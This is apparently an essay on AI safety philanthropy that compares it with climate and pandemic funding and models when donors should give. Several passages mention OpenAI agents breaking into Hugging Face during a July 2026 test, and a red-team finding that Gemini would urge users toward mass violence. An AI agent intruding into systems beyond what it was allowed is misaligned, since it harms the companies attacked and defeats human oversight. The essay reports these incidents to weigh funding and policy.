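COVID-19 changed a good deal outside the United States, though far less than the damage it did would have justified. CEPI doubled its fundraising, the Pandemic Fund was created, and WHO members adopted an agreement they had not seriously discussed in 2019. Some writers doubt that an AI warning shot would do much, because they think even a crisis as large as COVID-19 changed little. The failed US plans and the 2025 cuts support that view.

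The other reading is that advocates had too little ready while politicians were willing to spend. The timing partly supports this. Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief law in March 2021, six months before the White House published its detailed plan. IFP warned in 2022 that public support was probably at its peak and that each later bill would be harder to pass.

In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which Open Philanthropy had supported, published a plan for an "Apollo Program for Biodefense". The White House made the same comparison to the Apollo program eight months later, so early donations seem to have helped put the idea on the government's agenda. When Congress started cutting, supporters had a detailed plan with a price, but not enough political strength to protect it.

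More advance campaigning might still have failed, since Manchin's opposition blocked the whole bill. But if a $50 million campaign had raised the chance of winning the first $15 billion by one percentage point, it would have brought in an expected $150 million for preparedness. Even if that public money did only half as much good per dollar as the donors' own best grants, the campaign would have been worth more than it cost. Donors would have had to start building the coalition by about 2019 to have that chance in 2021, and in 2019 only a few private funders were paying for biosecurity.

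## AI safety funding up to late 2026

AI safety also began with very few donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started funding it in 2015 and soon became the largest donor. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Smaller donors had little to give, and the Long-Term Future Fund had granted only about $2 million to AI work by December 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies.

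### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX launched the Future Fund, with AI safety among its main causes. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it could give up to $1 billion. By September it had promised about $160 million across all its causes. FTX's bankruptcy two months later left many of those grants unpaid.

The money did some harm even to people who never received it. Some had left secure jobs to start AI safety projects because funding looked plentiful. After the collapse, funding fell to roughly its earlier level while more people competed for it, so funders rejected projects that would once have won grants.

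### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 and expects to commit more than $1 billion over the whole year, about six times the 2024 figure.

Much of the growth comes from larger grants. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. That grant is almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to this work in all of 2024. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

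The Redwood and Epoch grants total $138 million, or about $58 million a year. If Coefficient Giving counts the whole sum in the year it approves a grant, some of the $1 billion will pay for work in 2027 and later. The field's spending has therefore probably grown more slowly than the commitments.

Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because it thinks powerful AI may be close, based on rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. It is also preparing its grantees for new donors. This is risky because it has encouraged them to plan for budgets that few other donors could cover, and some may have to shrink again if the new money does not arrive.

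To move faster, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after first discussing the idea. The grant funds an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Fast Grants promised decisions in two days, but its largest grants were $500,000.

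Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact. Its technical safety team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, yet it made more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. One of its grantmakers judged that the extra grants did about as much good per dollar as the earlier ones. If so, good projects had been going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. But a funder is not a neutral judge of its own grants, and most of these are too recent to have shown results.

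Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million.

Estimates of total AI safety funding are rough. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be less than 40%. But other estimates from about that time attributed more than half of the total to its main donor, Good Ventures. The $450–750 million may include policy work that the $168 million leaves out.

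### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest sums that could reach AI safety come from the companies building the most powerful AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. That comparison is a little unfair because the foundation gained access to large resources only that autumn, through OpenAI's restructuring.

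The foundation has since sped up its giving. In March 2026 its chair said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience" (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

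Only part of the $1 billion is for AI safety, as it also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. Even the resilience programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on children as well as the safety of AI models. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets alone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It had sold shares at $83 each, which brought in $81.3 billion, more than any earlier public offering, and put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways in which its shares could become donations:

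- **The company's own fund.** Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has no timetable yet for giving money away.
- **Employee giving.** About half of the staff have joined a donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees.
- **The founders' pledges.** Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

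The value of all three changes with the share price. The founders' pledges were worth about $79 billion in October at the latest private price (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A few weeks later they were worth $112 billion at the offering price, though the founders had pledged nothing more. TechCrunch valued the fund and the employee programme together at $156 billion on the first day of trading, but their value had fallen to about $144 billion at the close two trading days later. That $12 billion drop is about 12 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

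Most of the shares cannot be sold or donated yet. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of theirs, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders may have to wait up to a year, although some of their shares could become available after about six months.

The table shows how far each sum has got. It values Anthropic shares at $87.64, their closing price on 23 November.

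| Source | Amount | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Committed, or expected to be by the end of the year; some grants run for several years |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $25 billion | Pledged; $1 billion in grants approved and several hundred million paid |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, all causes | About $74 billion | Set aside inside the company; no timetable for giving |
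| Anthropic employees and company match, all causes | About $70 billion | Pledged; most shares locked until spring |
| Anthropic founders, all causes | About $118 billion | Voluntary pledges, with no dates or recipients |

Anthropic's other giving suggests that AI safety may get a small share. Canelakes lists $440 million that the company has paid or promised separately from the fund. Of this, $200 million is for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million is for a fellowship that places workers in charities, and $50 million is for charities around San Francisco. The remaining $40 million went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Employees and founders may choose differently, since they control their own donations.

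### How much will arrive, and when

The best-known estimate of the coming money is from May 2026, before Anthropic filed to go public. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI at $220 billion, the Anthropic founders' pledges at $90 billion, and employee giving at $60 billion, for a total of $370 billion. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion annually. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the figure would be over $100 billion a year.

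Ransohoff called this "napkin math" and warned that the companies could stumble as FTX had. Her estimate also covers donations to every cause. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed her estimate in July in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He thought the figures were reasonable as rough orders of magnitude, but pointed out that they depend on the value of two volatile companies and that nobody has seen a surge in giving this large before. He thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure of $40 billion a year suggests.

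Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thought the estimate could be far too high because even wealthy people have tended to give a steady 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would produce only $3.7–5.6 billion a year, about a tenth to a seventh of Ransohoff's figure. The comparison fits the Anthropic founders better than the OpenAI Foundation, which already holds its money for charitable purposes. Berger expects the foundation to eventually be subject to the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion.

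Reich and Berger also disagreed about donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Reich fears that financial advisers will persuade newly rich employees to leave their money in these funds for years. Berger replied that the funds pay out an average of around 20% of their assets a year, far more than foundations do. Reich answered that many accounts could pay out nothing without this showing in the average, and that the industry does not publish figures for individual accounts.

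Past pledges partly support Reich's doubts. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, a promise many billionaires have made since 2010 to give away most of their wealth, "looks underwhelming". Soskis, the historian who studied philanthropy's role in the health care law, told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to "empty the safe".

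Reich also said the estimate could be too low because Anthropic employees may give faster than earlier generations of rich donors. Many of them expect AI to create great abundance within 10 or 20 years, fear a catastrophe, or both. People who expect abundance have little reason to save money for charity after that, and people who fear a catastrophe have even less.

The comparison with FTX is limited because a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud, while Anthropic has a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It is still useful because shares in legitimate companies can also fall. A slump in AI stocks would shrink the OpenAI Foundation's assets, the founders' pledges and employee giving all at once.

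### What large funders still avoid

Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 appeal for more donors that some good projects do not suit Good Ventures, such as conservative groups that could influence AI policy. By early 2025 Good Ventures had also stopped funding research on whether AI systems might be conscious, along with some groups in the online community where many early AI safety researchers met. As a private foundation, it cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

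Money from Good Ventures can also be a handicap. A group working on European policy may be more persuasive if its donors are European, and a conservative group may be more persuasive if its donors are conservative. Many grantees want to get less than half of their income from any one source. If a group wants Good Ventures to provide no more than half of its budget, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. But that second dollar has a cost, because Good Ventures could have spent it on something else.

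For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar in AI safety. The estimate dates from October 2025, before Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled. More money may since have filled some of the funding gaps, but it may also have lowered the value of Good Ventures' next dollar, which would make filling the remaining gaps more valuable by comparison.

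Some of the funding gaps are small. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million, less than 1% of the Resolution grant. One gave $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence when asked. Google then reduced the rate at which Gemini complied with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests for the EU AI Office, which gained the power to enforce rules on advanced AI in August 2026 but could not do all its own testing. Another $100,000 went to a British think tank for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release and has been losing political support.

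The new donors may also neglect some kinds of work. Those whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI shares may not want to support campaigners who want to stop those companies from building more powerful models. Coefficient Giving's main donors have faced a similar conflict, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it, Pollard reports.

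### Whether the 2026 break-ins attracted donors

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether this or similar incidents brought new donors to AI safety. Foundations' tax records for late 2026 may not be public until 2028.

The largest known response came from OpenAI itself, which committed $1 billion to cyberdefence in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The programme offers AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services in the United States. It may make computer break-ins less damaging, but it is company spending rather than a gift from a new donor.

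Coefficient Giving committed $352 million the month after the break-in, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate what the agents had done. But Coefficient's grants had already doubled in 2025, and it attributes its urgency to faster AI progress and the prospect of new donors, not to the break-in. The largest pledges also came before the break-in. OpenAI's foundation had announced its $25 billion commitment by March 2026, and Anthropic's founders had made their 80% pledge by January.

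## Which features of climate and pandemic funding carry over to AI safety

In climate, the largest sums followed a jump in public alarm, while AI safety's largest pledges did not. A donor therefore can't assume AI safety will develop as the older fields did, and has to check each feature separately. The table lists rough judgements on seven of them.

| Feature of the older fields | Does it carry over? | Main evidence from AI safety |
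|---|---|---|
| Few donors before a crisis | Yes, but this period is ending | One large funder and a few small ones paid for most early work |
| More donors after attention rises | Partly | The largest pledges came before the 2026 break-ins |
| Organisations need years to grow | Yes | Funders and grantees are both short of experienced people |
| Policy windows open without warning | Yes | A failed test and a resignation led to talks in Congress |
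| Opponents organise as stakes rise | Partly | The White House resists regulation, but OpenAI has asked for some |
| Governments outspend donors | Not so far | AI companies and their shareholders have the most money |
| Attention fades | Too early to say | Members of Congress were still writing bills five months after the break-in at Hugging Face |

### Neglect and new donors

AI safety began with as few donors as the older fields, and climate philanthropy was still about 20 times larger than AI safety philanthropy in the mid-2020s. But a model that misbehaves can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so AI companies have a reason to pay for some safety work themselves, whereas coal companies had no such reason to close their own plants.

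In theory, an AI company will keep spending on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more powerful. A donor who funds the same kind of work mostly replaces money the company would have spent. The break-in at Hugging Face probably raised the amount that companies are willing to spend, so they would now pay for more safety work without donors. Work that no company profits from is likely to stay neglected for longer, such as campaigns for laws that the industry dislikes and methods for checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

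New donors are arriving because AI companies have risen in value, and public attention explains less of the growth than it did in climate. Many of the people who own shares in these companies were already worried about AI. People in the field are also planning around donations that have not arrived. In *Noah Birnbaum's quick takes*, Birnbaum says many people in the San Francisco Bay Area are making funding decisions on the assumption that a great deal of money will come very soon, and he asks for somebody to write the best case that it won't. AI safety groups could therefore expand too much in expectation of donations, as some people did before FTX collapsed. Climate groups in 2017 did not face this risk with Jeff Bezos's $10 billion, because nobody knew it was coming.

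### Slow organisations and sudden windows

The fields are most alike in how long organisations need to build relationships. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, notes that many policies in the Inflation Reduction Act were fairly new when it passed, but the organisations behind them were often much older. They had spent years getting to know politicians, their staff and the press. The essay concludes that people worried about AI should build such organisations before settling on an agenda.

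Campaigners in other fields commonly allow six to ten years for a major reform. Most of the recent growth in AI safety that Coefficient Giving has funded is less than two years old.

Technical research may be able to grow faster than local organising, because a laboratory can buy more computing power within days and organisers have nothing similar to buy. But the laboratory still needs people who can judge which results are useful. Earning a legislator's trust also takes as long as it did in 2009.

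Policy windows have been as hard for donors to predict in AI as in the older fields. In September 2026 three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, the main motive was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

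Elections are the exception, because everyone knows their dates. Democrats passed their climate law in 2022, during two years of full control of the federal government, and Republicans undid much of it once they had full control. Donors know that a new Congress starts work in January 2027, even though they cannot know when the next AI incident will happen.

### Opponents and governments

In 2009 a coal industry group cited Al Gore's advertising budget to raise money for its own advertising. AI campaigns could escalate in the same way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that AI-related campaign money is likely to be far larger in the 2028 election than in the 2026 midterms.

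However, the AI industry is not united against regulation. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). *To Address AI Risks* points out that few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged climate change for much of the climate movement's history, while many AI researchers openly say their technology is dangerous.

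Donors should not rely too much on corporate support for regulation. Corporate backing did not bring the Republican votes that cap and trade needed, and a company can favour regulation in general but oppose the version that would slow it down.

Opponents of AI rules also have an argument that coal companies lacked. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI may well bring large medical and economic benefits, which makes it harder to argue for restraint.

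Governments have not yet outspent donors on AI safety as they did on COVID-19 vaccines, and they may never need to. Cutting emissions means replacing much of the world's energy system, at a cost of trillions of dollars, while *To Address AI Risks* predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount by comparison. But governments can add legal power, such as the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

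A donor to AI safety is therefore more likely to displace money from companies or other donors than from a government. Some donors are paying for work that governments can't do alone, as Founders Pledge did when it funded tests for the EU AI Office. That could change if Congress creates a large regulator with its own testing staff.

### Whether attention will fade

Funding for outbreaks fell after each one ended. Something similar could happen with AI if safety spending rises and falls with the number of incidents. An incident would alarm people, companies and governments would spend more on safety, fewer incidents would follow, and spending would fall again.

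*Notes from the other existential risk* describes the same pattern after floods and heatwaves. People are shocked, someone offers a less alarming explanation, and then news coverage shifts to other subjects. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the less alarming explanation was that the agents were in a test with their safeguards deliberately switched off.

But AI differs from pandemics in ways that could keep attention high. Years usually pass between major outbreaks, while AI companies release more powerful models every few months and more incidents are likely. People also use AI at work, which reminds them of it even when there has been no incident.

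But attention to AI may not help AI safety much. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI. The least common worry, at 27%, was AI systems acting against human wishes. During COVID-19, most donations paid for immediate relief and very little went to preventing the next pandemic. Public concern about AI could likewise produce a lot of money for retraining workers and little for alignment research.

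### Comparing the speed of growth

Foundations' climate giving grew roughly eightfold from 2008 to 2019, doubling about every three years and eight months. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are set to grow about sixfold from 2024 to 2026, doubling about every nine months.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because one describes a whole field and the other a single funder. A single funder can multiply its grants as soon as its main donor agrees and its staff can manage them. A field's total also includes funders that give the same amount each year, give less or stop giving.

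A rough correction gives a much smaller difference. The whole AI safety field received perhaps $450–750 million in 2024. If every funder except Coefficient Giving gave the same amount in 2026 as in 2024, Coefficient Giving's extra $830 million or so would bring the field to about $1.3–1.6 billion, two to three times the 2024 total. By comparison, climate foundations doubled their giving from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2021.

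AI safety funding is therefore probably growing somewhat faster than climate funding did at its fastest. Growth among other AI safety funders would raise the estimated growth rate, and spreading long grants over the years they cover would lower it.

### The dispute over warning shots

Many AI safety donors hope that a warning shot would persuade governments to act. Since at least 2022, some writers in the field have argued that the response to COVID-19 shows it would not.

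One argument that an AI disaster would change little is based on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and gave governments an obvious reason to restrict such work. Few people had a stake in continuing it, it made little profit, and public agencies often paid for it, so governments could have stopped it by withholding grants. Yet in 2022 the US government was still funding some of these experiments. AI has far more money behind it and its dangers are harder to explain, so on this view governments would be even less likely to restrict it after a disaster.

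Other writers reply that one case is weak evidence, because a government can handle one problem badly and another well. Governments fixed their computers before the year 2000, helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Some of these successes were easier than they look. For example, few people fought to keep ozone-destroying chemicals because manufacturers had good substitutes. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better precedent, since many governments had strong reasons to want them. But the great powers also wanted to keep other countries from getting them, and bomb material is much harder to make than AI software is to copy.

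The small number of AI developers is another reason for hope. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people and companies that emit greenhouse gases with the handful of laboratories that build the most powerful AI. A pandemic response needs hospitals, factories and health departments across a whole country to work well, while an AI safety rule might have to bind only six companies. This advantage may not last. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, who warn that controlling AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

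Even without a new law, a warning shot might persuade a company's managers to delay a model or spend more on security, if only to avoid lawsuits. No company is in the same position after a natural outbreak.

The sceptics' comparison also mixes decisions about spending with decisions about regulation. The largest US failure after COVID-19 was that Congress would not pay for preparedness. AI rules avoid that problem because they need much less public money, but they face a different obstacle in the wealth of the companies they restrict. COVID-19 shows that a disaster does not guarantee a response, but it is a poor guide to how likely one would be after an AI disaster.

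### The 2026 incidents as a first test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, so it is evidence only of how governments react to a small warning. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

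Congress came no closer to passing a law before the election. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

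On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". By the end of the month, the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Everett and Gold also reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's safety talks had stalled.

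The White House chose a voluntary approach to AI. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

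On 3 December the task force and the companies set the first deadlines for four goals of their agreement. The agreement is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Donors will soon be able to see whether the companies keep these promises.

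Congress also returned to the subject after the election. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and is still a draft for discussion.
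- **The MONITOR Act** would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but worry about its timing. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029.

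The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the dispute. Five months after the break-in, the United States had no new safety law, as the sceptics would have predicted. But the companies agreed to audits within three months, and legislators had detailed bills within five. By comparison, the White House took about 18 months after COVID-19 reached the United States to publish its main preparedness plan.

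The break-in may not be the only cause of this, because other incidents and the Anthropic resignation happened in the same months. The window seems to have closed in September and reopened after the election. A group with enough money to keep its staff through the autumn could have used both openings, but one that spent everything in August would have missed the second.

The writer Roman Krznaric argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. *Notes from the other existential risk* applies this to AI safety and concludes that the field has had a small crisis and has plenty of ideas, but still lacks a broad movement behind them. Skocpol made much the same criticism of the 2009 climate campaign.

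### Differences that could break the comparison

The most serious difference is that AI safety may have a deadline. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* points out that the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within several years. Climate donors who lost in 2010 could try again in 2022. If the experts with the shortest timelines are right, AI donors may get only one or two attempts, and organisations that need ten years to mature will be too late.

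Nobody knows whether there is such a deadline, or when. *To Address AI Risks* said in 2023 that the most serious dangers were far enough off to leave time for patient preparation. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against treating any single point as the one after which it is too late to act. Campaigners had come to speak of 1.5°C of warming that way, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that all was not lost. The essay suggests looking for preparations useful in any scenario. For a donor, that favours grants that would do some good within two years and still be useful in ten.

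AI safety also gets much of its money from people who got rich from the AI industry. The closest parallel in climate and pandemic philanthropy is the Sierra Club, which took money from the gas industry for its campaign against coal but eventually stopped. AI safety groups would find it much harder to refuse money from shareholders in AI companies, because few other donors could replace it.

Holding AI shares has some advantage for donors, because they tend to rise when AI is progressing quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. But a serious AI accident could make the shares fall. Many of the field's donors could then be much poorer just as a policy window opened, unless they had already sold some of their shares.

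The third difference is that AI safety has no agreed measure of progress. A climate donor can estimate the tonnes of carbon that a closed coal plant would have emitted, and a vaccine funder can estimate deaths prevented. *To Address AI Risks* notes that warming is measurable, while AI's capabilities and especially its risks are not. If safety work succeeds, the result may be a year without a disaster, which could also happen by luck.

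Researchers can measure some narrow results, such as the fall in how often Google's Gemini complied with requests to promote violence, but no one can calculate how much those results reduce the chance of catastrophe. A study like Drake and York's of coal plant closures would be very hard to do for alignment research. Donors who wait for better evidence may therefore learn less than climate donors did. They will also find it harder to tell when additional donations have stopped doing much good.

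### Whether the parallels help donors decide

Even parallels that hold may be of little practical use. *What AI governance can learn from climate* argues that people who work on AI have ignored thirty years of experience with a similar problem. Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, agreed with many of the article's parallels but saw few "actionable implications" in them. He thought they mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving, politically divisive problem.

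The article's author accepted that it was more of a diagnosis than a guide, partly because it was written for climate readers as well as AI readers. The author then offered three lessons:

1. Governments should set thresholds for what an AI model can do, and require tests before a company releases a model that might cross them. The treaty that protected the ozone layer worked because scientists gave policymakers specific things to measure. The author admits that AI changes so quickly that such thresholds are hard to set.
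2. An international agreement should make leaving expensive. Countries could quit the Paris Agreement at no cost, while the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.
3. Campaigners should work through organisations that already have political access, since trust takes years to build.

The first two lessons are mainly for people who draft laws and treaties, but donors can also use them to judge proposals. The White House agreement does poorly on the second because it is not binding. The third lesson bears directly on where to give. The health care campaign of 2009 is an example, since it worked through existing unions and community groups. An AI safety donor who expects a window in 2027 could pay an established group with members in many states to hire a few AI specialists. That would probably take months, while building a new national organisation would take years.

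## Working out how to spread donations over time

A donor deciding whether to wait needs to know how much better a later opportunity must be to make up for the delay. A short formula gives a rough answer. It compares a dollar held for t years with a dollar given today:

V = (1 + r)^t × S × (F₀/Fₜ)^η × Q

- **r** is the yearly return on the invested money.
- **S** is the chance that giving will still matter after t years. It is lower for people who expect powerful AI soon.
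- **F₀ and Fₜ** are the field's yearly funding now and after t years.
- **η** (the Greek letter eta) is how fast new funding lowers the value of the next dollar. At η = 0 it has no effect. At η = 1, doubling the funding halves the value of the next dollar.
- **Q** is how much better the later openings are for other reasons, such as new evidence or an open policy window. Q = 1 means they are no better.

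Waiting does more good if V is above 1, and giving now does more good if it is below 1.

### A two-year example

Suppose a donor can earn 7% a year, there is an 80% chance that giving will still matter in two years, and the field's funding triples in that time. Tripling is fast but plausible, since AI safety funding probably grew two- to threefold between 2024 and 2026. With η = 1 and Q = 1, a held dollar is worth 1.07² × 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.31 of a dollar given now. Later openings would have to be about 3.3 times better than today's to justify waiting. With η = 0.5, the held dollar is worth 0.53, and openings 1.9 times better would be enough.

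| η | Value of the held dollar if Q = 1 | Q needed to justify waiting | Q needed if funding only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

η and Q are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for AI safety. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) changes over time. Some people in AI safety guess that doubling the field's funding would roughly halve the value of a further dollar, which means η = 1. But the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who saw no drop in value as the technical team's grants grew would put η near 0, at least while good projects were waiting for somebody to assess them.

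Forecasts give some idea of S. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, or roughly 9% within two. If donations stop mattering once such AI arrives, S over two years is about 0.73 for Kokotajlo and 0.91 for Ord. With η = 1 and tripled funding, later openings would have to be 3.6 times better under Kokotajlo's forecast and 2.9 times better under Ord's. The difference between their forecasts therefore matters less here than the choice between η = 0.5 and η = 1.

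Future funding is hard to predict too. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never going public. The company went public in November 2026.

### What the older fields suggest about η and Q

COVID-19 vaccines show how much funding can grow after a crisis starts. The US government spent $337 million on mRNA vaccines before the pandemic and $31.6 billion in its first 27 months, about 94 times as much. With η = 1, a donor who had saved money for vaccine development would have needed later opportunities to be about 94 times better than earlier ones for waiting to do as much good. With η = 0.5, those opportunities would still have needed to be almost ten times better.

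Donors who waited did have one large advantage, since they knew a pandemic had come. If the chance of a pandemic that bad is 27.5% over ten years, knowing that it has come makes a vaccine grant about 3.6 times as valuable, which is a high Q but well below ten.

Fast Grants did well that same spring because its founders chose work that the new money had not reached. It would have looked pointless to a donor who considered only the total funding for COVID-19 research. When estimating F, a donor should therefore use the funding for the kind of work they have in mind rather than the total for the field.

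Climate philanthropy gives more support for waiting. Foundation giving doubled between 2019 and 2021, and climate donors had little reason to fear that giving would soon stop mattering, so S was close to 1. For a donor who waited those two years, opportunities needed to be only 1.7 times better with η = 1, or 1.2 times better with η = 0.5. The 2020 election opened a policy window that may well have provided opportunities that good, judging by Founders Pledge's grant to the carbon-removal group Carbon180. But Founders Pledge could use the window only because other people had already paid to build the group.

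Q can also fall below 1. For work on existing federal energy programmes, Founders Pledge's discounts for political risk imply a Q of about a third after the Republican victory in 2024.

### Formal models of timing

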